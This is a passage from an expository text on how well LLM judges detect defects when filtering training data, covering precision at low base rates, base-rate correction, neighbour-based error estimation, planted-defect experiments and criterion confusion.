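When 10% of documents are noisy, the filter removes two clean documents for each noisy one and leaves the corpus only slightly cleaner. When 1% are noisy, it removes more than 20 clean documents for each noisy one. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on the criterion. A developer with plenty of web text may accept it to remove instructions on making weapons, but probably not to remove spelling mistakes.

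Precision is also hard to estimate from a small test. Suppose a judge gets 184 of 200 independent pairs right. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08/200), or 1.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval for its pair accuracy runs from about 88% to 96%, which is enough to show that the judge detects the defect. But if the judge also flags 10 of the 200 clean originals, the interval for its false positive rate runs from about 2% to 8%. With a true positive rate of 23% and a base rate of 10%, precision could then be anywhere from 24% to 56%. If the pairs come from a few source documents, the uncertainty is larger, because errors on similar texts tend to occur together.

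### Two error rates for each criterion

A single accuracy figure also does not show which kind of mistake the judge makes. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten statements. Zhu had put each statement in the answer or left it out, so the true verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, returned usable verdicts on 180 of the answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the statements. Nearly all its errors were false accepts, in which it judged a missing statement to be present. It made this error on 10.4% of the missing statements, but rejected only 0.1% of those that were there (false rejects).

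If we treat a missing statement as the defect, those rates give a true positive rate of 89.6% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a 1% base rate, precision would be about 90%. A judge with false positive and false negative rates of 4.7% would have about the same overall accuracy on Zhu's answers, but its precision at that base rate would be 17%. The 90% figure is uncertain because Zhu's interval for the false reject rate goes up to 0.3%, which would lower precision to 75%.

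The errors were also concentrated in a few checklist lines. The 180 answers covered 13 questions with 130 different lines, and five of those lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. Zhu therefore recommends reporting both error rates for each line as well as overall. For a judge of training data, this means reporting both rates for each criterion, because a combined figure for accuracy, style and harmfulness could hide the fact that the judge was useless on one of them.

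### Recovering the share of noisy examples

Once a developer knows both error rates, they can estimate how noisy the corpus is, even though they don't know which examples are noisy. With TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, the flagged share is TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate). Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the 10% column of the table, the judge flags 676 of 10,000 documents, or 6.76%. The formula gives (6.76 − 5)/(22.6 − 5) = 1.76/17.6 = 10%, which matches the true rate. The formula comes from a 1978 method for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models and shows that it stays valid when the test set and the real data have different base rates, whereas several rival corrections do not. A planted-defect test needs this property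 because half of its examples are noisy, while the corpus may have very few noisy documents.

The correction still requires the judge's two error rates to be the same on the test examples and the corpus. Suppose its false positive rate is 5% on the test examples but 6% on the corpus. The formula then gives a base rate of 15% when the truth is 10%, and 6.6% when the truth is 1%. If the false positive rate on the corpus is 4% instead, a true base rate of 1% comes out as −4.6%, which is impossible. The formula divides the mismatch by TPR − FPR, so the error in the estimate is larger when the judge is weak. If TPR equals FPR, the flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

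*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a judge's error rates can change a great deal with the source of the text. Two judges marked answers to exam questions written by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a TPR − FPR of 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's, so using one set of error rates for both would have done little harm. In biology, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. The lowest of the eight values was 0.09, for Mistral Large, and its interval included zero. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A developer comparing the noise in two corpora could make the same mistake by assuming that the judge's error rates are the same on both.

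Sampling error grows in the same way. If the developer in the worked example measures the judge's rates on 200 clean and 200 noisy examples, the corrected base rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points under Lee and colleagues' formula, even with unlimited ratings. An estimate of 10% would be compatible with anything from zero to about 26%. Checking 400 random documents by hand instead would give a standard error of 1.5 points.

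Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge corrected with human labels beats using the same number of human labels directly. If the judge is equally accurate on clean and noisy examples, it needs an accuracy of about 93% at a 10% base rate and 99% at a 1% base rate. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Labels for planted defects cost almost nothing, which changes the comparison, but the judge may catch planted defects more or less often than natural errors.

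### Combining a few labels with many ratings

The correction treats the measured error rates as exact. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead estimate the base rate and both error rates together, using a small set with human labels and a much larger set with only the judge's verdicts. They choose the three values that make the observed counts most probable (a *maximum-likelihood* estimate), restricting each error rate to a range that the human labels support.

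In the earlier table of 100 worked solutions, the judge flagged 8 of 10 noisy solutions and 9 of 90 clean ones. With the 75% intervals that Shen and colleagues use, the true positive rate could lie between about 60% and 88%, and the false positive rate between about 7% and 15%. More labels narrow these ranges. Restricting the estimate to the ranges keeps it from drifting to implausible error rates when labels are scarce, but biases it if the true rate lies outside them.

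An error in the false positive rate causes more bias when noise is rare, because it applies to all the clean examples. In the analysis by Shen and colleagues, an equal error in the true positive rate causes a ninth as much bias at a 10% base rate and a ninety-ninth as much at 1%. A developer screening for a rare defect should therefore label more clean examples than noisy ones.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, with Llama models as judges. It reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives, roughly the same gain as collecting 10% more human labels. A version that grouped examples by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. The larger gain suggests that one pair of error rates is often too crude for a whole dataset.

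### Estimating the errors without labels

KR-20, a standard measure of consistency, can be computed without any labels. It measures how well the items on a test agree with each other, and it depends on the test set at least as much as on the judge. Zhu found a KR-20 of 0.5223 on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 on the true verdicts, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

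DS², a method for choosing instruction data, achieves more by adding an assumption about similar examples. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts from a *score transition matrix*, a table of the probability that an example with true score *i* receives score *j* from the judge. A perfect judge's table would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. For a yes/no judge, the table has two unknowns, the true and false positive rates.

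To estimate the matrix, Pang and colleagues convert each example to an embedding and find its two nearest neighbours. They assume that all three examples have the same true score, that the judge errs on each independently, and that its error rates are the same across the dataset. Under those assumptions, they can work out the error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judge's three scores. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) proved that agreement among three neighbours is enough to identify a unique matrix, and tested the method on images.

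Take the yes/no judge from the earlier table again, with a base rate of 10%, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Someone without labels can still count three things:

- the share of examples flagged: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%
- the share of neighbouring pairs with both flagged: 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 7.3%
- the share of neighbouring triples with all three flagged: 0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 5.21%.

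If these shares are *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, the judge's true and false positive rates are the solutions of *x*² − *sx* + *q* = 0, where *s* = (*m*₃ − *m*₁*m*₂)/(*m*₂ − *m*₁²) and *q* = *sm*₁ − *m*₂. Here *s* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.08, so the solutions are 0.8 and 0.1. If the judge is better than random, the larger one is the true positive rate. The correction formula then gives a base rate of (17 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 10%.

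The matrix shows how many scores are wrong but not which ones. In the table of 100 solutions, the matrix would imply that 9 of the 17 flags were mistakes. DS² ranks the examples by how much their scores differ from their neighbours' scores, then replaces the scores that differ most with ones that fit the neighbours.

Pang and colleagues applied this to about 300,000 instruction-response pairs, which three 2024 models had rated for rarity, complexity and informativeness. They estimated that GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly between adjacent scores, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B made more errors, and larger ones. They then selected 10,000 examples by corrected score and diversity, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them. Correcting the scores before selection raised the average on five benchmarks from 60.2% to 61.4% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, from 59.2% to 60.2% with Llama and from 60.7% to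 61.1% with Mistral. Training on all the data gave 57.7%.

Across two trained models, three judges and three ways of selecting data, the correction raised the benchmark average in 15 of 18 comparisons, lowered it in two and left one unchanged. The improvement is fairly consistent, but most gains were about a point or less, and one of the five benchmarks had only 200 questions. A higher average also doesn't show that the corrected scores are closer to the truth. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which later used DS² to separate low-scoring from high-scoring examples, describes the DS² scores as estimates rather than verified labels.

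### When neighbours mislead

*Beyond Images* (2022), a follow-up on tasks with less informative embeddings, notes that the method works only if neighbours have the same true label. This is doubtful for factual accuracy. The two pencil solutions from the start differ in a few digits, so an embedding model would probably place them close together even though one is clean and the other noisy. DS² might then change the correct verdict on the noisy solution to match its clean neighbours. If errors are scattered so evenly that an example's neighbours provide no information about it, flags on neighbouring examples are independent, so *m*₂ equals *m*₁² and the equation for *s* becomes zero divided by zero.

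Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a single word can reverse a text's meaning. They argue that their criteria go beyond correctness, and that averaging over the whole dataset makes up for some mismatched neighbours. This is reasonable for rarity or complexity, which similar texts often share, but it doesn't help a developer whose criterion is factual accuracy.

Pang and colleagues also point out that after correction more examples have scores close to their neighbours' scores. With Llama as the judge, the share of examples whose scores differed from their neighbours' by at most one point on average rose from 58.3% to 78.8%. This is weak evidence, because the correction works by moving scores towards those of the neighbours. It can also make accurate scores worse. Since 3 was the most common score, many examples rated 5 had neighbours rated 3 and lost their high rating, so Pang and colleagues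 had to limit such changes.

The assumption of independent errors is the most troubling one, because neighbours share a topic and therefore much of the item effect. A judge could ignore the criterion and flag every text on certain subjects, which make up 17% of the corpus. If neighbours always share a subject, they are always flagged together, and all three shares are 17%. The equations then give a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, even though the judge checked no facts.

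## Experiments with deliberately damaged examples

When researchers deliberately damage a good example, they know which copy is noisy and why. Many judges pick the clean copy more than 90% of the time in such tests. Their accuracy depends heavily on the kind of defect, who introduced it, and whether the judge can see the clean copy. A judge that is accurate on pairs may still be an imprecise filter.

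### Building a test pair

The researcher starts with an example they have reason to trust, such as a textbook answer, and makes a copy with one defect. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses four types of defect. A clean example might be the sentence "Bread dough usually rises faster in a warm kitchen, provided the yeast is alive."

| Defect | What changes | Noisy copy |
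|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact | Adds a plausible invention | The same sentence, plus "Warmth releases an enzyme called panerase." |
| Reversed logic | Flips one relationship | "Bread dough usually rises more slowly in a warm kitchen, provided the yeast is alive." |
| Overclaim | Removes a hedge | "Bread dough always rises faster in a warm kitchen, provided the yeast is alive." |
| Omission | Deletes a limiting condition | "Bread dough usually rises faster in a warm kitchen." |

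Every claim in the copy with the omission is still true, so a judge that checks each claim for accuracy will find nothing wrong. The copy counts as noisy only if the criterion covers completeness.

Researchers can plant some defects with a simple rule, such as changing the first number in a sentence. They often have a language model write the defects instead, because it can produce a wider range of natural-sounding errors, but models don't always follow the instructions. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes made the wrong kind of change, or described an error it had not put into the text. They had 17 graduate students compare the damaged answers with the originals and accept a defect only if it should lower the answer's score.

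The clean and damaged copies of an example should differ only in the defect. If the damaged copies are always longer, a judge that prefers short answers will seem accurate without noticing any errors, so careful researchers match the two copies in length and style. They also show each pair in both orders to offset position bias.

### Seven judges and four defects

Li, Liu and colleagues built 2,092 pairs from exam questions in medicine, law, science and logic; school mathematics problems; and questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o expanded short official answers into explanations of three to five sentences, then wrote a noisy version of each answer with one of the four defects. Each defect had 523 pairs.

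A separate call to GPT-4o rated how subtle each planted error was from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o rewrote the noisy answer up to three times if it scored below 4. 431 pairs never reached 4. One of the researchers read all of these and confirmed that the planted error was there, and leaving them out changed no result by more than 2.4 percentage points. No one read the other 1,661 pairs as part of the quality checks, which is a weakness because if GPT-4o had failed to plant an error, the rating call might have mistaken the missing error for a very subtle one.

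The judges saw every pair in both orders and chose the answer that was better overall, meaning "more accurate, complete, and reliable". The experiment therefore tests how well they judge overall quality rather than a single criterion. The table gives each judge's pair accuracy, averaged over the two orders.

| Judge (year) | Fabricated fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
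| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 97% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 91% | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 92% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 81% | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 80% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 67% | 88% | 94% | 95% |

Of the 28 figures, 23 are above 90%. The three 2024 models were much worse than the others at spotting fabricated facts, perhaps because spotting them takes more specialised knowledge. For example, most people could tell that warm dough doesn't rise more slowly, but fewer know whether panerase exists.

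The ranking of judges on omissions is almost the reverse of their ranking on fabricated facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge of fabrications and the worst of omissions, while GPT-4o-mini was the worst on fabrications and tied for the best on omissions. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is −0.86, but with seven judges this only describes the group tested.

Length may partly explain why some models did well on omissions. Deleting a condition tends to shorten the noisy answer, so a judge that favours long answers will often pick the clean one because of its length. The models that did well on omissions include the ones most easily misled by padding. Li, Liu and colleagues padded the noisy answer to double its length, and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly both with and without the padding in only 51% of cases, compared with 93% for Sonnet.

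To check whether the judges reached correct verdicts for the right reasons, the researchers had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read 700 of the judges' explanations. It found that 89% identified the planted error. A person reviewed 120 of Sonnet 4.6's decisions and disagreed with 10, all of which were too strict. Most correct verdicts on the full set therefore came from noticing the defect rather than from a lucky guess or a general impression.

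### Two sets of harder items

Most scores on the full set are above 90%, so it barely separates the better judges. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore collected the 245 items that at least one of the seven judges got wrong when the correct answer came first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score on these items, 89.7%, but scored only 59.2% on omissions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.5% overall and 70.5% on omissions. Only 39 of the 245 items were omissions, so the 95% interval for Sonnet's omission score is wide, from 46% to 72%.

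This selection is circular, because an item is included only if one of the judges under test failed on it. The selected items therefore exaggerate those judges' weaknesses, and a different group of judges would have produced a different selection. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fabricated facts, for example, drops from 67% on the full set to 12.5% on the selected items.

The selection also missed many errors. On the full set, Sonnet gave about 146 wrong verdicts on omissions, only about 32 of them on the hard items. The others must have occurred when the correct answer was in second place, since a mistake in the original order would have put the item in the hard set. A test that used only the original order would therefore have missed most of Sonnet's errors on omissions.

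To avoid the circularity, the researchers built another hard set without looking at the judges' mistakes. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about 288 of the original pairs and had it add a minor flaw to each clean answer and one or two true statements to each noisy one. This worked for 139 pairs. Sonnet again had the highest overall accuracy, at 76.3%, but scored 36.7% on omissions. Four other judges scored between 33% and 38% on omissions, while GPT-4o-mini scored 51.7% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.7%. Sonnet no longer did worse than Haiku on this set.

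With only 30 omission pairs, these figures are imprecise, but they support the paper's general point that a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on omissions. They are weaker evidence that the judges were wrong, because both answers in these pairs have a flaw and the noisy one has extra correct information. A judge looking for the better answer overall could reasonably prefer the noisy one, especially if the missing condition is minor, so making pairs harder in this way also makes their labels less certain.

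### The same defects from another model

GPT-4o planted all the original defects, so the results might have been specific to the kind of defects it writes. Li, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 plant new ones in 200 of the same clean answers, with the same instructions and the same subtlety check. GPT-4o rated the two sets as about equally subtle (3.88 and 3.82 on average), yet every judge did worse on Sonnet's defects for all four types, by an average of 17.8 points. On fabricated facts, Llama-3.3-70B scored 40 points lower, and Sonnet scored 22 points lower even though it had planted those errors.

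The ranking of the judges changed much less. It was identical for fabricated facts and similar for reversed logic and overclaims, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.84. For omissions the correlation was only 0.25, but Sonnet still came last and GPT-4o-mini tied for first. Planted defects are therefore safer for choosing between judges than for predicting how many errors the chosen judge will catch. The 97% accuracy on fabricated facts, for example, is specific to fabrications written by GPT-4o.

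### Scoring one answer at a time

A judge that filters documents by scoring them one at a time has no clean copy to compare against, as it would in a matched pair. Doddapaneni and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of the two formats in 2024, but their main judge was GPT-4-Turbo, so the study is best read as history. They had GPT-4-Turbo answer 500 prompts, planted 1,884 defects of 22 kinds in its answers, and made another 516 edits, such as paraphrases, that should not have changed the judge's verdict.

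For single answers, a defect counted as detected if the damaged copy scored lower than the original. For pairs, it counted as detected if the judge chose the original; the judge could also call a tie. The table shows results for answers to factual and reasoning questions.

| What GPT-4-Turbo did | Factual errors detected | Reasoning errors detected | False alarms on harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
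| Scored one answer | 33% | 78% | 17% |
| Explained, then scored one answer | 46% | 75% | 29% |
| Scored one answer on a named criterion, with a rubric | 24% | 63% | 3% |
| Compared a pair | 48% | 64% | 7% |
| Compared a pair on a named criterion, with rules | 58% | 68% | 28% |
| Scored one answer beside a reference answer | 89% | 96% | 37% |

When judges scored single answers, they detected fewer of the damaged ones if the prompt named the criterion and supplied a rubric. The rubric's scale ran only from 1 to 3, so a small factual error may not be enough to lower the score. Widening the scale to 5 helped slightly.

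The judge detected more of the damaged examples when asked for an explanation than when given the rubric (46% against 24%), but it also changed its score after more of the harmless edits (29% against 3%). The gap between detections and false alarms is 17 points with the explanation and 21 with the rubric, so the rubric may have made the judge less likely to change its score after any edit, rather than worse at telling damage from harmless edits. This comparison is rough, because the harmless edits were not confined to factual answers.

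The reference answer made the largest difference, but the reference was the undamaged original, so the judge had only to spot what had changed.

Detection also varied widely by defect. When GPT-4-Turbo gave only a score, it caught 81% of calculation errors and 86% of wrong units, but 56% of wrong final answers that followed correct working. In factual answers, it caught 30% of wrong numbers and 33% of wrong names, and when an essential fact was missing, it lowered the score in only 4 of 69 cases. It caught 11% of spelling errors. In some cases its explanation mentioned the error but its score stayed the same, so a developer who filters by score alone would keep those answers.

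The detection rate for missing facts was 6%, compared with 86% to 95% for omissions in the newer experiment. The newer experiment used judges that were one or two years newer, but it also showed them both answers. A judge given both bread sentences can see that only one mentions live yeast, while a judge given just the short sentence has to identify the missing yeast without that comparison.

### Falling scores as evidence

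Some experimenters report the fall in the average score instead of the share of pairs the judge gets right. Javaji and Zhu (2024), in *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a²+b²=c²?*, had language models write sets of five questions about a scientific statement. GPT-4 then made separate versions of each set, spoiling two or four questions in ways meant to reduce relevance, coherence or diversity. Three models scored the sets from 1 to 5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined their scores and comments into a final score.

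The relevance score fell from 4.8 to 1.0 as the damage increased, while the coherence and diversity scores fell less. Javaji and Zhu suggest that changing single questions doesn't always break the flow of a set, and that diversity is harder to reduce on purpose.

The result shows that the judges noticed heavy damage to relevance, but it provides little evidence about how they handle mild damage or whether their scores were right. GPT-4 was told to shift the focus subtly and leave one question in five unchanged, yet the score of 1.0 is the lowest possible. Either GPT-4 did more damage than it was told to, or the judges gave no credit for the relevance that remained. Unequal drops in the scores also don't show that the judges are better at assessing relevance than coherence, because nobody had measured how much damage each version contained.

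### How difficult a pair should be

A test can't tell good judges from bad ones if they all pick the better response in every pair, or if they are all guessing. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of building pairs of suitable difficulty. They wanted to use a pretrained model's ability to tell better responses from worse ones to predict how well it would do after further training.

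Li, Ma and colleagues first tested pairs of responses that differed naturally. They had a model write 32 responses to each medical prompt, then paired the response that best met a detailed rubric with the one that met it worst. GPT-5 picked the better of its own responses only 27.1% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked correctly 34.7% of the time on the same pairs. The researchers conclude that such pairs are too hard, because the real differences are subtle and the responses also differ in length, structure and wording.

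Difficulty alone can't explain these results, since guessing would give 50%. A preference for longer responses could bring accuracy below 50% if the responses marked as worse tended to be longer. So could wrong labels, or a scoring rule that counts unusable replies as errors. The results on the natural pairs are better evidence of a flawed test than of weak judges.

In the next version, a model found the passage relevant to one rubric item and rewrote it to break that item. The resulting task was too easy to rank models usefully. Pretrained Qwen3 models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters scored 79.2% and 80.6%. The paper attributes the task's ease to abrupt changes where the new text met the old, such as a shift in tone, which would let a model identify the noisy copy from surface form alone. This is plausible, but the scores don't show which clues the models used.

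In the final method, *controlled degradation*, Gemini 3 Pro writes a response that meets every item in the rubric, and GPT-4.1 checks it. Gemini then writes another response of about the same length that fails only the chosen items. GPT-4.1 checks that this response fails those items and meets all the others. If not, it sends the response back to Gemini with comments for another attempt. A noisy medical answer might recommend the wrong drug for a cardiac arrest but be good in every other way.

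Pairs are harder to judge when the noisy response breaks fewer items. On a set of complex instructions, the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3.1 chose correctly in 93.1% of pairs when the noisy response broke five items and in 70.1% when it broke one. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 92 of 100 sampled pairs. If the other eight labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score only 92% on that sample, so this procedure can't measure accuracies close to 100%.

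Pairs of moderate difficulty are the most useful for choosing between judges. Predicting how a filter will perform requires pairs with defects about as subtle as those in the corpus. The developer can't learn how subtle those are from synthetic pairs and has to read some of the corpus.

### A large effect that came from broken items

Broken items can make a planted-defect test misleading. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes an experiment in which they produced a large and convincing false result. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a true and a false answer about each of 500 Turkish texts, and judges had to choose the true one. One judge, GLM-5.2, was right 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English benchmark, so it seemed to be 32 percentage points worse in Turkish.

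Ballı tested this finding in several ways:

- The gap had first appeared with 50 items, and it was still there with 500.
- The developers' technical reports suggested that GLM models had seen relatively little text in languages other than Chinese and English, which offered an explanation.
- When Gemini wrote the Turkish answers instead, GLM's accuracy rose to 100%, which seemed to show an interaction between the writer and the judge.

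Then Ballı read 20 of the items. The program had applied the same five-token limit to writing answers as to judging them. That is enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but it cut DeepSeek's answers off after about two words. None of the false answers was usable. In a full count, 81% were the start of a phrase such as "Of course", 12% were copies of the true answer, and the rest were other fragments. With the limit raised, 98.8% of the answers were valid, and GLM chose correctly in all 80 pairs of the new test.

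The difference in answer length had pointed to the problem. DeepSeek's answers averaged two words and Gemini's about 45, which Ballı had noticed but interpreted as a reason short texts might be difficult for a weaker judge. Larger samples and tighter intervals couldn't help, because they give information about the judges' behaviour, not the items.

In software engineering, a *test oracle* is a way to decide automatically whether a program's output is correct. When a fixed rule creates the noisy examples in a test set, a program can act as the oracle by comparing each noisy copy with the clean copy to confirm that the rule made the intended change. There is no such check for a false answer written freely by a language model, so someone has to read it. To demonstrate the automatic check, Ballı used a program meant to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, but made it silently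 skip 20. Comparing the text before and after identified all 20.

The demonstration is easier than the original problem. A check for unchanged text would have caught the 12% of answers that were copies but missed the 81% that were cut-off phrases. A fixed rule also guarantees that the text changed, but the change may not affect how well the example meets the criterion.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items for every combination of writer, language and prompt before calculating any results, and reporting the length of the answers. If a share *p* of items is faulty, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* random items is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 99% chance requires 13 items when 30% are faulty and 44 when 10% are. If 5% are faulty, a reader of 20 items has only a 64% chance of seeing one. Even a 5% fault rate matters when judges score close to 100%, because a perfect judge will average 97.5% if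 the two answers are identical in 5% of pairs.

### Reliability by type of defect

Ballı's corrected test is also one of the few here with judges from 2026. GLM-5.2's perfect score on it shows that a current model can reliably reject a plainly contradictory answer. The score doesn't show how current models handle subtle omissions, and the figures for those come from models released in 2024 and 2025.

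*C2-Faith* (2026) altered single steps in chains of reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini detected 93% of changed numbers and 95% of changed operators, but 81% of errors that came with a moderate rewording of the step. The model detected errors near the end of a chain more often than those near the start.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. A majority vote among judges caught 87% of the faults, and a rule-based checker caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, because they missed different faults. For example, the judges caught 99% of swapped units, while the checker caught only 30%. A developer has good reason to use a program alongside the judge when it can test part of the criterion directly.

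The results were far worse for research manuscripts. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, reviewed manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. They detected 12.1% with an ordinary reviewing prompt and 22.2% with one that told them to verify the content. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any case in which the text had reversed a trend. This task is closer to filtering real documents than most paired tests are, because a manuscript is much longer than a paragraph-length answer and has no clean copy beside it. Both models are older and weaker than the best current ones.

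The table shows the main results. Guessing gives about 50% in the paired tests, so those figures are not directly comparable with detection rates for single texts, which also depend on how readily the judge flags undamaged texts.

| Defect | Judge and year | What the judge saw | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain contradiction of a text | GLM-5.2, 2026 | Pair | 100% of 80 | Ballı |
| Overclaim | Seven judges, 2024–25 | Pair | 94–99% | Li, Liu and colleagues |
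| Reversed logic | Seven judges, 2024–25 | Pair | 88–99% | Li, Liu and colleagues |
| Fabricated fact | GPT-4o-mini, 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Pair | 67–97% | Li, Liu and colleagues |
| Omission | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025, to GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | Pair | 86–95% | Li, Liu and colleagues |
| Omission, with a flaw in the clean answer too | Seven judges, 2024–25 | Pair | 33–57% | Li, Liu and colleagues |
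| Changed number in a reasoning step | o4-mini, 2025 | Chain of reasoning | 93% | *C2-Faith* |
| Calculation error | GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | One answer | 81% | Doddapaneni and colleagues |
| Wrong number in a factual answer | GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | One answer | 30% | Doddapaneni and colleagues |
| Missing fact | GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | One answer | 6% | Doddapaneni and colleagues |
| Spelling error | GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | One answer | 11% | Doddapaneni and colleagues |
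| Errors in a research manuscript | Pixtral-Large, 2024, and Qwen2.5-VL, 2025 | One manuscript | 12–22% | *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* |

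## Whether a judge responds to the criterion it was given

A judge can prefer the clean copy in nearly every test pair without measuring the property named in its prompt. For example, it might give a page with a false statement a low score for accuracy but an equally low score for grammar. The accuracy score alone would make the judge appear to work. To find out what a score measures, researchers also need to test edits that don't affect the named property, since these shouldn't change the score.

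### Faults that lower the wrong scores

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 altered copies of each of 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. Each type of alteration targeted one quality, such as grammar, simplicity or agreement with the source text. Fixed rules produced four of the types, and GPT-4 wrote the other 14 from handwritten examples. The judges rated each copy from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, one criterion at a time.

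The table shows how many points GPT-3.5-turbo deducted for four of the alterations. The originals scored about 5, so a score could fall by at most about 4. Bold type marks the criterion each alteration targeted.

| Alteration | Grammaticality | Simplicity | Coherence | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Uncommon phrases | 0.17 | **0.80** | 0.04 | 0.07 |
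| Sentences out of order | 0.17 | 0.06 | **0.15** | 0.14 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.54 | 2.91 | **3.68** |

The judge overreacted to some faults under every criterion and missed others even when the prompt's criterion directly covered them. A spelling mistake lowered a text's non-contradiction score by more than a point, though it contradicts nothing. Conflicting facts lowered the grammaticality score three quarters as much as they lowered the non-contradiction score. Shuffling sentences barely changed the scores, even for coherence, and deleting a sentence lowered the informativeness score by only 0.11.

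The researchers recruited 40 people to check which criteria each alteration should affect. When they had detailed definitions, the recruits' judgments matched the researchers' expectations in 94% of cases. But the recruits saw altered copies of only four texts, so they checked the types of alteration rather than the full set of copies.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5-turbo at lowering the targeted score, but it also lowered the other scores more. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically for evaluation, did worst on both measures.

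Better prompts hardly helped. GPT-3.5-turbo gave much the same scores whether the prompt defined a criterion in a paragraph or only named it, except for unfamiliar terms such as "non-hallucination". It remained oversensitive to grammar and contradiction even when the prompt contained no criterion, which suggests that it falls back on a default idea of good text. Hu and colleagues also tried telling the judge to consider only the criterion, having it list the relevant faults before scoring, and having it check its own rating, but the improvements were small or inconsistent. A developer who gives a common word a special meaning, such as "quality" for factual accuracy alone, may therefore get scores for the ordinary meaning.

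This kind of confusion makes a data filter remove the wrong documents. A true but badly spelled forum post could lose a point for accuracy and fall below the threshold, while a well-edited page that omits a condition stays in.

These judges date from 2023, and stronger models may confuse criteria less. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 26 judges on Thai bar exam essays, using a rubric that covers both the final answer and the legal reasoning. The weakest judges graded on only one of the two. One, labelled Mini, gave high marks to any essay with the right answer, even if the reasoning was poor. Another, labelled Nano, put every essay without the decisive citation in the same band, whatever its answer. More capable judges settled on one of two defensible readings of the rubric. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses,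 however, concludes that judges do not reliably apply rubrics as formal rules.

### Invariance and construct sensitivity

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores the two halves of such a test separately. It sorts edits by whether they change the correct verdict. Suppose the criterion is whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, and a trial on clay soils supports the claim "This fertiliser may raise yields on clay soils". Putting the claim in bold leaves the correct verdict the same, but replacing "clay" with "all" changes it.

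Whether an edit should change the verdict depends on the criterion. Making the wording more formal would not change a verdict on overclaiming but could change one on tone. The size of the edit doesn't matter, because a single added word can turn a sound claim into an overclaim, while the claim can stay sound even when the whole paragraph is rewritten.

If *J*(*x*) is the judge's verdict on a text *x*, and *Tx* is the text after an edit *T*, the two numbers are:

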